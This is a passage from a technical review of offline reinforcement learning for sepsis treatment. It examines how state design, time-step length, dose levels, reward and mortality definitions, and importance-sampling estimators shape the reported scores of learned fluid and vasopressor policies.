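The state should include earlier doses but not the dose the policy is about to choose. That dose can enter the state by accident when researchers summarize measurements and treatments over the same four hours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) built a state of 48 variables from each 4-hour window, including fluid intake and output, and defined the action as the fluid and vasopressor given in a 4-hour window. If both cover the same window, the state already reveals the fluid dose. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (June 2026) still used a 48-variable state with fluid intake and output.

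Such a leak damages the evaluation as well as the policy. A model of the behaviour policy can predict the doctor's dose from the state and assign it a probability near 1. Doctors then appear never to have chosen any other dose for such patients, so the records appear to contain no evidence about the alternatives.

The SOFA score can cause a less visible leak, because its points for circulation depend on the vasopressor dose. If a group computes SOFA over the same window as the action, the score partly reveals the dose. Average blood pressure over the window has a similar problem, because it includes readings taken after the drug began to work.

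*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies* avoids these leaks by ending the state at one interval and taking the action from the next. Its state still includes the highest vasopressor dose and the total fluid so far, which briefly summarize past treatment. Choosing that summary is a clinical question. According to Gottesman and colleagues, whether a prediction about a vasopressor needs the last dose, the cumulative dose or every dose depends on the problem.

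Some groups deliberately put a treatment in the state. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019) counted fluids and mechanical ventilation as part of the patient's condition and left vasopressors as the only action. This makes the problem smaller, but a similar simplification caused problems for Gottesman's group. When their program could decide only whether to intubate a patient, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did, because it had learned to recognize patients who needed more care and could recommend no other treatment. The overuse disappeared once fluids and vasopressors were added as actions.

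### Clusters and neural encoders

The next step turns the measurements into a state. The AI Clinician does this with k-means clustering, which starts from randomly chosen centres and can group the same data in different ways. To test how much this matters, Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' current measurements into 100 clusters, learned a sepsis policy, and repeated the process four times from different random starts. The four new policies recommended the same treatment as the original only 26 ± 5% of the time. With 200 clusters instead of 100, agreement with the original policy fell to 14 ± 2%.

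Two policies that picked at random among 25 actions would agree 4% of the time, so these policies agree more often than chance. If the group counted only exact matches, which seems likely, some of the disagreements may be between neighbouring dose levels. Even so, a rerun would usually change a patient's recommended treatment, and clinicians would have no basis for calling either version more correct. Each of the AI Clinician's 500 candidate models had its own clustering, so its published doses also reflect one grouping among many.

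Clusters of current measurements also leave out the patient's history. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) included the previous 12 hours of treatment. It combined the variables into five scores, chosen to correlate strongly with the doctors' actions and the patients' outcomes, then formed 200 clusters. This is a sensible way to look for confounders, which by definition are related to both actions and outcomes.

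Neural encoders replace the clusters with a list of numbers that summarizes everything recorded so far. *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning* compared seven of them on 19,418 patients from MIMIC-III. It trained each encoder to predict the patient's next measurements, learned a policy from the resulting states, and scored the policies with WIS. Six used the patient's history, and the seventh, a plain autoencoder, used only the current measurements.

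The encoders that predicted best did not produce the policies with the highest scores. The decoupled dynamics module had the lowest prediction error, 0.465, but its policy scored below the plain autoencoder's. The neural controlled differential equation, a model designed for irregular measurements, had the second-highest error, 0.489, but its policy scored far above all the others. There may be a clinical reason for this, or WIS may give that policy a high score for some other reason. Either way, a low prediction error is weak evidence that a state is good enough for choosing treatments.

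### What does "dose level 3" mean?

Most groups follow the AI Clinician and set dose levels by the quartiles of the non-zero doses in their own cohort. Each non-zero level then has about the same number of records, which helps with estimation. But the cutoffs depend on who is in the cohort. For example, a cohort that includes only patients who needed both drugs will probably have higher quartiles.

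Fixed limits avoid this. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) used limits chosen for clinical relevance, while *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies* fitted its limits to the non-zero doses of its training patients. The table shows the fluid levels for a 4-hour step, assuming the fitted limits are in millilitres.

| Fluid level | Fitted to training patients (*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies*) | Fixed limits (Sun and Tang) |
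|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 65 mL | under 500 mL |
| 2 | 65 to 293 mL | 500 to 1,000 mL |
| 3 | 293 to 626 mL | 1,000 to 2,000 mL |
| 4 | over 626 mL | 2,000 mL or more |

A patient who receives 600 mL of fluid in four hours is at level 2 in Sun and Tang and at level 3 in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies*. In the AI Clinician, where the top level began at 530 mL, the same patient is at level 4. Two policies can therefore both favour level 3 while recommending very different amounts of fluid. Readers can compare them only if both papers give the limits of each level in physical units.

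The top dose level has no upper limit, so a policy that recommends level 4 does not specify how much to give, and its estimated value reflects the mixture of large doses in the records. Vasopressor doses are similarly ambiguous because researchers usually record the highest dose in the window. Ten minutes at a high dose therefore counts the same as four hours at that dose.

Not all studies use 25 actions. The 2021 study with 200 clusters used 30, combining five fluid levels with six vasopressor levels, and *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* used four. A policy with only four actions has fewer ways to disagree with the doctors, so we can compare even how often two policies match clinical practice only if both choose from the same set of actions.

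### Five choices varied on the same patients

Lu and colleagues ran the broadest test of these choices. They applied a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the long-term value of each dose, to the first 72 hours of ICU data from 7,956 patients with sepsis. Their baseline combined settings from earlier sepsis papers, with some changes. It had 1-hour steps, 25 actions, and a state that included cumulative past doses. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, summarized the patient's history, and the reward was the immediate change in predicted mortality.

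They then varied the length of the time step, the reward, the type of recurrent network, the random seed, and whether the state included past treatment. For most settings they trained five models and kept the one with the highest estimated value. They compared how often each policy recommended each of the 25 actions for the test patients, because they considered the available value estimates too unreliable to rank the policies.

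Leaving past treatment out of the state had the clearest effect. Without it, the policy recommended a vasopressor at every time step for every patient. Average recommended doses rose to between 1.6 and 1.8 times the baseline for vasopressors and between 1.7 and 3.1 times for fluids. Lu's group attributes this to the mechanism in the example of the 200 patients. Doctors give less treatment to patients who have already had a lot, and those patients do worse, so more treatment looks better than it is when the history is missing. Three earlier sepsis papers that used deep Q-networks had left past treatment out of the state.

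The other choices also changed the policy, but in ways that are harder to explain:

- **Time step.** With 4-hour steps instead of 1-hour ones, the policy recommended vasopressors 40% more often and fluid alone 34% less often.
- **Type of network.** A GRU, a close relative of the LSTM, recommended fluids significantly more often. It also reversed part of the time-step effect, because with a GRU the longer steps increased overall fluid use by 20% and more than doubled the use of the maximum fluid dose.
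- **Reward.** Rewarding longer-term outcomes led to more frequent high fluid doses and more variation between seeds.
- **Random seed.** Fluid recommendations stayed fairly stable from one seed to another, but vasopressor recommendations varied widely. The estimated values of these policies were similar.

The result for random seeds is the most worrying, because a seed has no clinical meaning. If several very different policies score about the same, a doctor cannot use the score to choose between them. The seeds may also explain some of the differences between settings, especially in vasopressor doses, because each setting was represented by the best of only five runs. The effect of past treatment is more convincing because it was large, appeared with both types of network and matches what theory predicts. It was even stronger with the GRU, whose policy recommended the maximum dose of both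 drugs most of the time.

The baseline policy was not sensible either. For patients with a SOFA score under 5, the learned policies were five to seven times as likely as doctors to recommend vasopressors. For the sickest patients, they rarely recommended the high doses that doctors commonly gave. Lu and colleagues suspect that the algorithm relied on unsupported actions, meaning treatments too rare in the data for it to estimate their effects.

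This experiment is from 2020, and newer methods restrict the policy to doses that doctors use. Sun and Tang used one such method, batch-constrained Q-learning, and many of their policies scored higher than the doctors. But the policies still distributed doses very differently from the doctors, which Sun and Tang say may limit the policies' clinical usefulness. A policy's recommendations therefore still need to be checked, even with this restriction.

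### What can happen inside four hours?

The AI Clinician's 4-hour time step drew criticism almost at once. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure drops sharply, then recovers almost immediately after a doctor starts a vasopressor. If all this happens within one 4-hour window, the average pressure can look normal, and a program could learn that giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure is good treatment. Jeter's group used 1-hour steps instead.

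Komorowski and colleagues replied that the 4-hour step was a trade-off with the data available and that later versions might use a shorter one. They also doubted that reacting faster to blood pressure would answer the main questions about sepsis, because clinicians had been trying that for decades.

Lu and colleagues describe the same trade-off in statistical terms. Shorter steps would be better with unlimited data, because the state would be closer to what the doctor knew when choosing the dose and the policy could respond sooner. But when data are limited, the extra flexibility can make the learned policy unstable. Going from 4-hour to 1-hour steps raises the number of decisions in a 72-hour trajectory from 18 to 72, while the trajectory still has only one outcome.

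Shortening the time step only partly solves the problem of order within a window, because even a short window can include measurements taken after a treatment began. In *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, Schulam and Saria (2018) showed that averaging data into windows can bias a model used for decisions, and described the bias as a form of confounding. Lu's group dealt with it by ending the window when a treatment began. For a treatment that began at 2:45, the window covered 1:45 to 2:45, and later measurements went into the next window. The state therefore included only what the doctor could have seen before the treatment.

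A simpler solution is to take the state from one fixed window and the action from the next, as Sun and Tang did. This keeps the effects of a treatment out of the state, but it can remove the reason for the treatment too. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this happens with insulin. Among 12,238 patients in MIMIC-IV who received insulin infusions, they found about 41,000 cases in which staff changed the infusion rate in response to a high or low glucose reading. The median delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one.

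With delays this short, the glucose reading and the insulin change it prompted fell in the same window in more than 70% of pairs, and the share grew with longer windows. In the processed data, the insulin change then looks like a response to the previous window's glucose level, and the reading that prompted it looks like a result of the insulin. Vasopressors also act within minutes, so sepsis data probably contain many similar reversals, although Frost's group did not measure them. Moving the edges of the windows, as Lu's group did, avoids these reversals if each window contains only one treatment change, but a 4-hour window can easily contain several.

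### One, two, four and eight hours compared

Sun and Tang ran what they describe as the first controlled comparison of time steps for sepsis. They processed MIMIC-III data in steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours and trained policies on each version. To keep the patients identical, they included only the 18,377 ICU stays that appeared in all four versions. This excluded very short stays, and only 5.9% of the remaining patients died. They scaled the limits of each fluid dose level to the length of the step, so level 3 always meant 250 to 500 mL per hour.

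The time step affected each stage of the process differently. The error in predicting the next measurements rose from 0.229 at 1 hour to 0.268 at 2 hours, 0.401 at 4 and 0.436 at 8, as expected when predicting further ahead. The model of the doctors' behaviour was most accurate at 4 hours, with an average AUROC of 0.814 across the 25 actions, compared with 0.772 at 1 hour and 0.775 at 8 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

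To compare the policies fairly, Sun and Tang tested each one on all four versions of the data. To test a 4-hour policy on 1-hour data, for example, they repeated each action over four steps. To test a 1-hour policy on 4-hour data, they assumed that it would repeat its first action for the whole four hours, since the data contain nothing in between. A 1-hour policy therefore gets no benefit in this test from its ability to react quickly.

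The table gives the WIS values for the more stable set of policies, with the effective sample size (the equivalent number of equally weighted patients) in brackets. Survival earned 100 and death 0, and the evaluation did not discount rewards, so the values are close to survival percentages. The doctors' value was 94.09.

| Policy trained with | Tested on 1-hour data | Tested on 2-hour data | Tested on 4-hour data | Tested on 8-hour data |
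|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour steps | 95.82 (48) | 93.48 (74) | 94.87 (163) | 94.12 (341) |
| 2-hour steps | 96.26 (47) | 95.16 (81) | 94.87 (163) | 94.13 (327) |
| 4-hour steps | 97.58 (26) | 91.35 (45) | 94.92 (162) | 92.66 (311) |
| 8-hour steps | 93.33 (50) | 91.80 (81) | 94.37 (144) | 94.06 (306) |

Sun and Tang conclude that the policies trained with 1-hour and 2-hour steps were the best and most stable overall. The evidence for this is weak. Fifteen of the 16 confidence intervals include the doctors' value, and the other starts at 94.12, just above it. At a mortality of 5.9%, an effective sample of 48 patients contains about three deaths, so one more or one fewer death changes the value by about two points. On the 4-hour data, the four policies are almost indistinguishable.

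FQE does not settle the question, because on the 4-hour data it gave all four policies the same value, 95.30, and the reported confidence intervals all lie above that value.

In a second set of policies, Sun and Tang trained a neural network to imitate the doctors during learning, instead of using a fixed model based on similar patients. The ranking of the time steps changed. The policy trained with 8-hour steps now had the highest value on the 2-hour data, 96.88, but its effective sample size was 2.19. Sun and Tang set a minimum effective sample size for choosing policies, and 9 of the 16 policies in this set fell below it on the test patients. They chose these minimums by hand and acknowledge that this could have skewed the results.

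The comparison also does not control for how heavily later rewards are discounted. Sun and Tang report a single discount factor for learning, 0.99 per step. Over 72 hours, this reduces a reward of 100 for survival to 48 with 1-hour steps and to 91 with 8-hour steps. Training with shorter steps therefore gave less weight to distant outcomes, which may explain some of the differences between the policies. Setting the discount per hour would make the comparison fairer.

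Nobody can check these estimates against what would have happened to the patients, but Frost's group could make that check for insulin using a simulator of 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. They generated records with irregular decision times, trained three algorithms on the original and processed versions, and let the resulting policies treat virtual patients. All the policies trained on 4-hour windows did worse than the data-generating policy, and up to 60% worse than those trained on the original records. Yet FQE on the windowed data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as those of the data-generating policy.

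These results do not transfer directly to sepsis. The simulated decisions came at random intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours, so every 4-hour window merged at least two of them. The simulator also has only a few variables, which may make it more sensitive to lost detail. But the experiment shows that testing a policy on records processed the same way as its training data can hide serious harm caused by the processing.

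Few researchers have adopted methods that keep the original timing, although such methods have existed for years. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 and found that 43 had resampled their data into regular steps, while only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022) adapts standard algorithms to decisions at irregular intervals, and *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a sepsis simulator that runs in continuous time.

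## How do the outcome and the reward change the score?

A policy's score depends on which deaths the researchers count, how heavily they discount them and whether they also assign rewards during treatment. For the same recorded treatment, the clinicians' own score can rise from 30 to 51 when only the discount factor changes, and some reward definitions make it negative.

### Which deaths count?

The AI Clinician's reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care, and Gottesman and colleagues used the same outcome. Raghu and colleagues used death in hospital instead, because too many things the database does not record can affect survival over three months. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*, used the AI Clinician's data but also switched to death in hospital, on clinical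 advice, to tie the outcome more closely to the treatment. Gao recorded a death only if it came within 48 hours of the patient's last observation.

Of the 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions used for the AI Clinician, 7.4% ended in death in the ICU and 11.3% in death in hospital, but 18.9% of the patients died within 90 days. Roughly two in five of the 90-day deaths therefore happened after discharge. If the outcome is death in hospital, the cases of patients who died later still receive the full reward for survival, including any who went home or to a hospice to die.

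Gao's outcome is narrower still because the data stop 48 hours after the onset of sepsis, so a patient who died on the sixth day would count as a survivor. His cohort follows the AI Clinician's definition, but only 9.2% of the patients count as deaths.

Even the mortality of the AI Clinician's own cohort is uncertain. In their 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues compared simulated patients with real ones and gave the actual mortality as 22.5%, not 18.9%. The difference is about 600 deaths in a cohort of that size. A different selection of patients could explain the difference, but they do not mention one.

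Two papers can also report very different mortality for what sounds like the same outcome. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, Purwanti, Kasih and Arisgraha (2026) applied Sepsis-3 to MIMIC-III and found that 73.6% of patients survived their hospital stay. The mortality of 26.4% is more than twice the 11.3% in the AI Clinician's cohort. The patients do not seem to have been much sicker, with an average SOFA score of 7.5 at onset against an initial 7.2 in the AI Clinician's cohort. Different exclusions may explain part of the gap, but the two research teams may also have labelled deaths differently.

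### Deaths after discharge

Measuring a 90-day outcome requires knowing what happened to patients after they left the hospital. Follow-up that stops before the outcome is known is called censoring. If a program assumes that every patient without a date of death survived, it assigns censored patients the reward for survival.

The MIMIC databases get their records of later deaths from different sources. According to PhysioNet, MIMIC-III uses the Death Master File of the US Social Security Administration. *Validation of an all-source composite mortality endpoint in the US population* describes a 2011 restriction on state-reported deaths in this kind of US data, and a three-year delay before new deaths appear in the public version. MIMIC-III runs to 2012, so some deaths among its last patients may be missing.

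MIMIC-IV's *patients table* draws its death records from the hospital's own system and the Massachusetts death registry, matched by name, date of birth and social security number. It covers one year after discharge and censors all later deaths. One year is long enough for a 90-day outcome, though the state registry would presumably miss a patient who died elsewhere. Version 1.0 had no deaths after discharge, so a "90-day" outcome would in practice have been death in hospital.

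### One group of doctors, many scores

The approximation from Gottesman and colleagues simplifies to V ≈ γᵀ × (100 − 200m), where *m* is the mortality, *T* is the number of steps and γ is the discount factor. The table uses it to show how these differences change a score at several mortality rates over 13 steps, with Gottesman and colleagues' discount factor of 0.95 and with the AI Clinician's 0.99.

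| Mortality | Value with γ = 0.95 | Value with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51 | 88 |
| 9.2% (Gao) | 42 | 72 |
| 21% (Gottesman and colleagues) | 30 | 51 |
| 40% (Jeter and colleagues) | 10 | 18 |

At a mortality of 21%, changing the discount factor adds 21 points to the score. Lowering mortality from 21% to 9.2% with γ = 0.95 adds only 12, and both gains occur without any doctor doing anything differently. The choice of outcome also changes the score, even for the same patients. The AI Clinician's trajectories averaged 14.4 steps, so with γ = 0.99 the doctors in its data would score about 54 if the outcome is death within 90 days, 67 if it is death in hospital and 74 if it is death in the ICU.

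The top row is a useful check on published results. With γ = 0.95 and 13 steps, a policy under which nobody dies is worth 51. Gottesman's group used a model of the patients to estimate a policy's value and got results as high as 70. To reach 70, the policy would have to prevent every death and also shorten the average trajectory by about half, which is a good reason to distrust the model.

The length of a trajectory affects the score because discounting shrinks later penalties as well as later rewards. With γ = 0.95, a 100-point penalty for death shrinks to 77 points at the 5th step and 40 at the 18th, so a policy that only postpones death gets a better score. In most sepsis data, the penalty comes at the last recorded step, even if the patient died weeks later. The discount then depends on the length of the hospital's record, which has little to do with how long the patient lived.

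Gao's rewards are +1 and −1. Without discounting, a mortality of 9.2% gives the doctors a value of 0.82, while the 22.5% in Komorowski's reply would give them 0.55. Gao reports values above 0.9 for the best policies. That implies a mortality of at most 5% under his outcome, which doesn't measure whether patients died a week later.

### Rewards before the end

When survival is the only reward, a trajectory of up to 20 decisions receives one reward, at the end. Gottesman and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to judge any one decision, whereas a program that manages diabetes can earn a reward at every step for keeping glucose in range. Many groups therefore add smaller rewards for signs of improvement.

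The most common version uses the SOFA score and lactate. Luo and colleagues give it as

rₜ = c₀ × 1[SOFAₜ₊₁ = SOFAₜ and SOFAₜ₊₁ > 0] + c₁ × (SOFAₜ₊₁ − SOFAₜ) + c₂ × tanh(lactateₜ₊₁ − lactateₜ)

with c₀ = −0.025, c₁ = −0.125 and c₂ = −2. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, so the first term is a small penalty for organ failure that fails to improve. The second penalizes a rise in SOFA and rewards a fall. The third does the same for lactate, and the function tanh keeps it between −2 and +2 however large the change. At the last step the patient also earns +15 for survival or −15 for death.

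The reward gives much more weight to lactate than to SOFA. A fall in lactate of 1 mmol/L adds 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52, while a fall of one SOFA point adds 0.125. That change in lactate therefore counts about as much as a 12-point improvement in SOFA, half the length of the scale. Filled-in values can also produce rewards. If a carried-forward lactate of 5 mmol/L is replaced by a typical value of 2, the change adds 1.99, almost the maximum, without a new measurement.

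Luo and colleagues also tried a reward based on the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which nurses calculate from vital signs such as breathing rate, pulse and blood pressure. They chose it because some clinical studies suggest that it may work better than SOFA in managing sepsis. With the score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward is

rₜ = −NEWS2ₜ, with a further −1 at the last step if the patient dies

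Every step now carries a penalty, and the best possible return is zero. The clinicians' return on the test patients was −4.39. Luo's group argues that this design removes the need to tune weights between the parts of the reward. But the design still sets a weight, because the penalty for a death is only as large as the penalty for one step at the worst possible score. Even if a quarter of the patients had died, their deaths would account for 0.25 of the 4.39.

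This can rank a patient who dies above one who recovers. Without discounting, a patient who dies after three steps with a rescaled score of 0.8 has a return of −3.4, while one who recovers over 18 steps with an average score of 0.3 has a return of −5.4. The first return is higher because the penalties stopped when the patient died.

### Should a policy aim for blood pressure or survival?

Researchers disagree about whether to use intermediate rewards. Jeter and colleagues criticized the AI Clinician for leaving them out. They argue that fluids and vasopressors correct low blood pressure over a short period and do not treat the cause of sepsis. Doctors weigh such immediate goals against long-term ones. A program rewarded only for survival may never learn how the drugs relate to blood pressure.

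They gave the example of a patient from their own reconstruction of the AI Clinician. For much of a 15-hour period the patient's mean arterial pressure was below the recommended 65 mmHg, and the policy recommended no treatment.

Komorowski and colleagues agreed that avoiding low blood pressure matters but defended 90-day survival as "what matters to patients". Nobody knows the best blood pressure for a given patient, and randomized trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets. They also cited trials in which improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels was accompanied by worse long-term survival. They added that doctors already make this mistake when they give too much fluid to make the numbers look good. The example came from a different model, and the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no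 increase in vasopressors, which suggests circumstances missing from the data.

Komorowski's side has the better argument about what to measure. If raising blood pressure can increase deaths, a policy's success at raising it is not evidence that the policy is good. Jeter's side has a point that one reward per patient is very little to learn from, and Raghu and colleagues also named this as a weakness of their own survival-only reward. The two positions are compatible, because researchers don't have to score a policy with the reward they trained it on. They could train with intermediate rewards and then estimate survival alone. The training reward would still affect the doses, as Lu's group found when rewards for longer-term outcomes led to more frequent high fluid doses.

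### Seven rewards on the same patients

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, tested how much the reward matters by changing it while keeping the patients and the learning method the same. They used 14,012 patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 14.5% died, with 1-hour steps and 25 actions. Their rewards combined changes in three pairs of measurements:

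- SOFA and quick SOFA, a bedside version with three signs;
- mean arterial pressure and lactate, which help define septic shock;
- arterial oxygen and prothrombin time (how long blood takes to clot), which a separate model had picked out as the best guides to mortality.

Using the three pairs singly, two at a time and all together gives seven rewards. Yu and Huang used inverse reinforcement learning to set the weights rather than fixing them by hand. This method infers the doctors' goals from their actions.

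They converted returns into mortality rates using a method that Raghu and colleagues had used. They estimated the long-term value of the doctors' actions on 80% of the data, grouped the actions in the other 20% by value, and calculated the share of patients in each group who died. This gave a curve relating return to mortality. They then estimated each policy's return with the doubly robust estimator and read its mortality off the curve.

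| Measurements in the reward | Estimated return | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA, quick SOFA | −0.028 | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure, lactate | −0.180 | 17.2% |
| Oxygen, clotting time | −0.025 | 14.7% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, blood pressure, lactate | 0.029 | 14.1% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, oxygen, clotting time | 0.037 | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, oxygen, clotting time | 0.231 | 11.3% |
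| All six | 0.155 | 12.2% |
| Clinicians | −0.029 | 14.5% |

Changing only the reward moved the estimated mortality from 11.3% to 17.2%. A group that had tried only blood pressure and lactate in the reward would have concluded that reinforcement learning increases mortality, while a group that had added oxygen and clotting time would have reported a treatment that saves 3 patients in 100. The reported margins of error are only 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, so they don't reflect how much the estimate depends on the reward.

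The scores do not show whether any of these policies would change mortality. The best reward combines two pairs that did no better than the doctors when used alone. Yu and Huang take this as evidence for balancing short-term and long-term goals, but there are less favorable explanations. Their formula counts a rise in lactate and a longer clotting time as positive, although both are bad signs. The reward therefore penalizes these changes only if their learned weights are negative, and the paper does not list the weights.

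The curve is a bigger problem because it describes the relationship between return and mortality under the doctors' care, where patients with falling lactate tended to survive. A policy trained to lower lactate could raise its return without saving anyone, and the curve would still give it a lower estimated mortality. With a reward for survival alone, the return at least measures deaths directly. The seven returns also may not share a scale, since each policy was trained on a different reward and the paper shows a single curve. A higher return should mean lower mortality, but the return of −0.025 is matched to a higher mortality than the return of −0.028, although that difference is well within the margin of error.

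### The clinicians' score in eight papers

The clinicians' own score is the natural baseline for a learned policy, but the table shows that it means little outside the paper it comes from. All the patients had sepsis, and all came from MIMIC-III except those in the Philips archive.

| Study | Deaths counted | Reward | Clinicians' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician (Philips archive) | In hospital, 16.4% | ±100, γ = 0.99 | 56.9 |
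| Gottesman and colleagues | Within 90 days, 21% | ±100, γ = 0.95 | about 30 |
| Jeter and colleagues | Within 90 days, 40% | ±100 | 15 to 20 |
| Raghu and colleagues | In hospital, 13.7% | ±15 | 9.87 |
| Sun and Tang | 5.9% | 100 or 0, no discount | 94.09 |
| Yu and Huang | 14.5% | Changes in measurements | −0.029 |
| Luo and colleagues | In hospital | NEWS2, −1 for death | −4.39 |
| Purwanti and colleagues | In hospital, 26.4% | SOFA, lactate and ±15, γ = 0.97 | 8.60, 17.76 or 17.50 |

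Rescaling helps only with the simplest rewards. Raghu's 9.87 out of 15 becomes 66 out of 100, which looks better than the AI Clinician's 56.9, but the two scores still come from different patients and possibly use different discounting. Rescaling can't recover the number of deaths from rewards that include lactate or NEWS2.

Purwanti and colleagues used WIS, FQE and a weighted version of DR, so the last row has three scores. The doctors' value should be easy to estimate, because their patients' returns are in the records and only need averaging. WIS does essentially that when it scores the behaviour policy, since every patient then has the same weight, and it gives 8.60. FQE gives 17.76, which is more than the 15 points for survival. The learned policy beat the doctors by 0.58 according to WIS and 0.66 according to FQE, but the two estimates of the doctors' value differ by about 9 points.

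## Can the estimators tell a good policy from a bad one?

In simulators, where researchers know each policy's true value, the better estimators rank policies fairly well. On intensive-care records, they often can't distinguish a learned policy from the doctors' own. Some estimates rely on the few patients who happened to receive the treatment the policy recommends, and others rely on a model's predictions about doses that nobody gave.

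### Reweighting recorded patients

Importance sampling starts from the probability of a trajectory. Write μ(a | s) for the probability that doctors give treatment *a* in state *s*. A trajectory is a chain of events, so its probability under the doctors' policy is a product:

P(trajectory under μ) = p(s₀) × μ(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × μ(a₁ | s₁) × …

The probability under the new policy π is the same product with π in place of μ. Dividing one by the other removes every factor that describes the patient, because a body responds to a dose in the same way whoever chose it. Only the treatment probabilities are left:

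w = [π(a₀ | s₀) / μ(a₀ | s₀)] × [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / μ(a_T | s_T)]

This importance weight is large for patients whose treatment the new policy would have made more likely. The ordinary importance sampling estimate for *n* patients is the average weighted return:

V_IS = (1/n) × Σ wᵢRᵢ

Suppose 100 patients each face a single decision about whether to receive a drug. Doctors give it with probability 20%, and the new policy always gives it. If 20 patients received the drug and 15 of them survived, each treated patient has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, everyone else has a weight of zero, and estimated survival is 5 × 15 / 100 = 75%. If by chance 30 patients had received the drug and 23 of them had survived, the estimate would be 5 × 23 / 100 = 115%, which is impossible.

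Over many such samples the errors average out, so the estimator is unbiased if μ is correct. But its variance grows quickly with the number of decisions. If doctors give the policy's preferred dose half the time, a patient whose doses match the policy for 13 steps has a weight of 2¹³ = 8,192. In a test set of 3,855 patients, one such survivor with a return of 100 would alone produce an estimate of 212, even though the maximum return is 100.

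Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V_WIS = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In the second sample this gives 23/30 = 77%. The result is now a weighted average of real returns, so it must fall within their range. However, it is biased in small samples. If only one patient matches the policy, the estimate is that patient's return, however good or bad the policy is. The bias shrinks as the number of matching patients grows.

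Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later doses cannot affect an earlier reward. This helps when rewards arrive throughout the stay. If the only reward is for survival at the end, its weight still includes the ratio for every decision.

Researchers usually soften a policy that always gives one dose, as the AI Clinician group did, by assigning a small probability to the other doses. A patient's weight then does not fall to zero when the doctor departs from the policy once. If the other 24 doses share a probability of 0.01, and doctors were equally likely to give the policy's dose or the one they chose, a single departure still cuts the weight by a factor of 0.99 / (0.01/24) = 2,376, so softening preserves less usable data than it seems to. It also changes the policy being evaluated, because the softened version departs from the original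 at least once in 12% of 13-step stays.

Clipping, another common fix, caps the weights to keep one patient from dominating the result, but the estimate then no longer corresponds exactly to the policy under test. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics with Factored Action Spaces* (2025) softened its sepsis policies with the same 0.01 and capped the weights at 1,000. In the example where doctors agree half the time, a matching patient would reach that cap at the tenth step.

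### How many patients are left?

The effective sample size measures how much information remains after weighting. The usual formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Four patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If their weights are 97, 1, 1 and 1, the effective sample size is 100² / 9,412 = 1.06, so the estimate is hardly better than one patient's outcome.

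For an unsoftened policy, the rate of agreement is enough to estimate roughly how many patients were treated as the policy recommends at every step. If the policy matches the doctors in 70% of steps, and the matches are independent, it matches all of a 13-step trajectory with probability 0.7¹³, or about 1%, which is about 37 of 3,855 patients. With 90% agreement the number is about 980, and with 50% it is less than one. Shorter time steps reduce the number sharply. Over 72 hourly steps, even 90% agreement leaves only about two patients.

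Gottesman and colleagues had a test set of that size, and on average only 25 patients received treatment that matched the learned policy at every step. These patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 steps for the whole test set, because clinicians have fewer chances to depart from the policy during a short stay. The score of a policy for managing sepsis over several days therefore came mostly from patients whose recorded stays ended within a day.

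To see how much better a policy could do, the group tried one that always gives the doctors' most common dose in each state. This policy is as close to the doctors' practice as an unsoftened policy can be, yet it matched only 167 patients, with an average of 6 steps.

Later studies on other treatments report similar or smaller shares. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, learned doses of a sedative from the records of a hospital in Seoul and tested them on records from Salzburg. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated policies for stroke drugs on a large patient registry. By contrast, the sepsis policy in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020) recommends several doses of nearly equal value, and the doctor chooses among them.

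| Study | Trajectories | Effective sample size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues, learned policy | 3,855 | 25 | 0.6% |
| Gottesman and colleagues, doctors' most common dose | 3,855 | 167 | 4.3% |
| Lee and colleagues, Seoul | 2,531 | 3.33 | 0.13% |
| Lee and colleagues, Salzburg | 274 | 8.00 | 2.9% |
| *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* | 44,894 | 93.6 | 0.21% |
| *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* | 4,189 | 2,801 | 67% |

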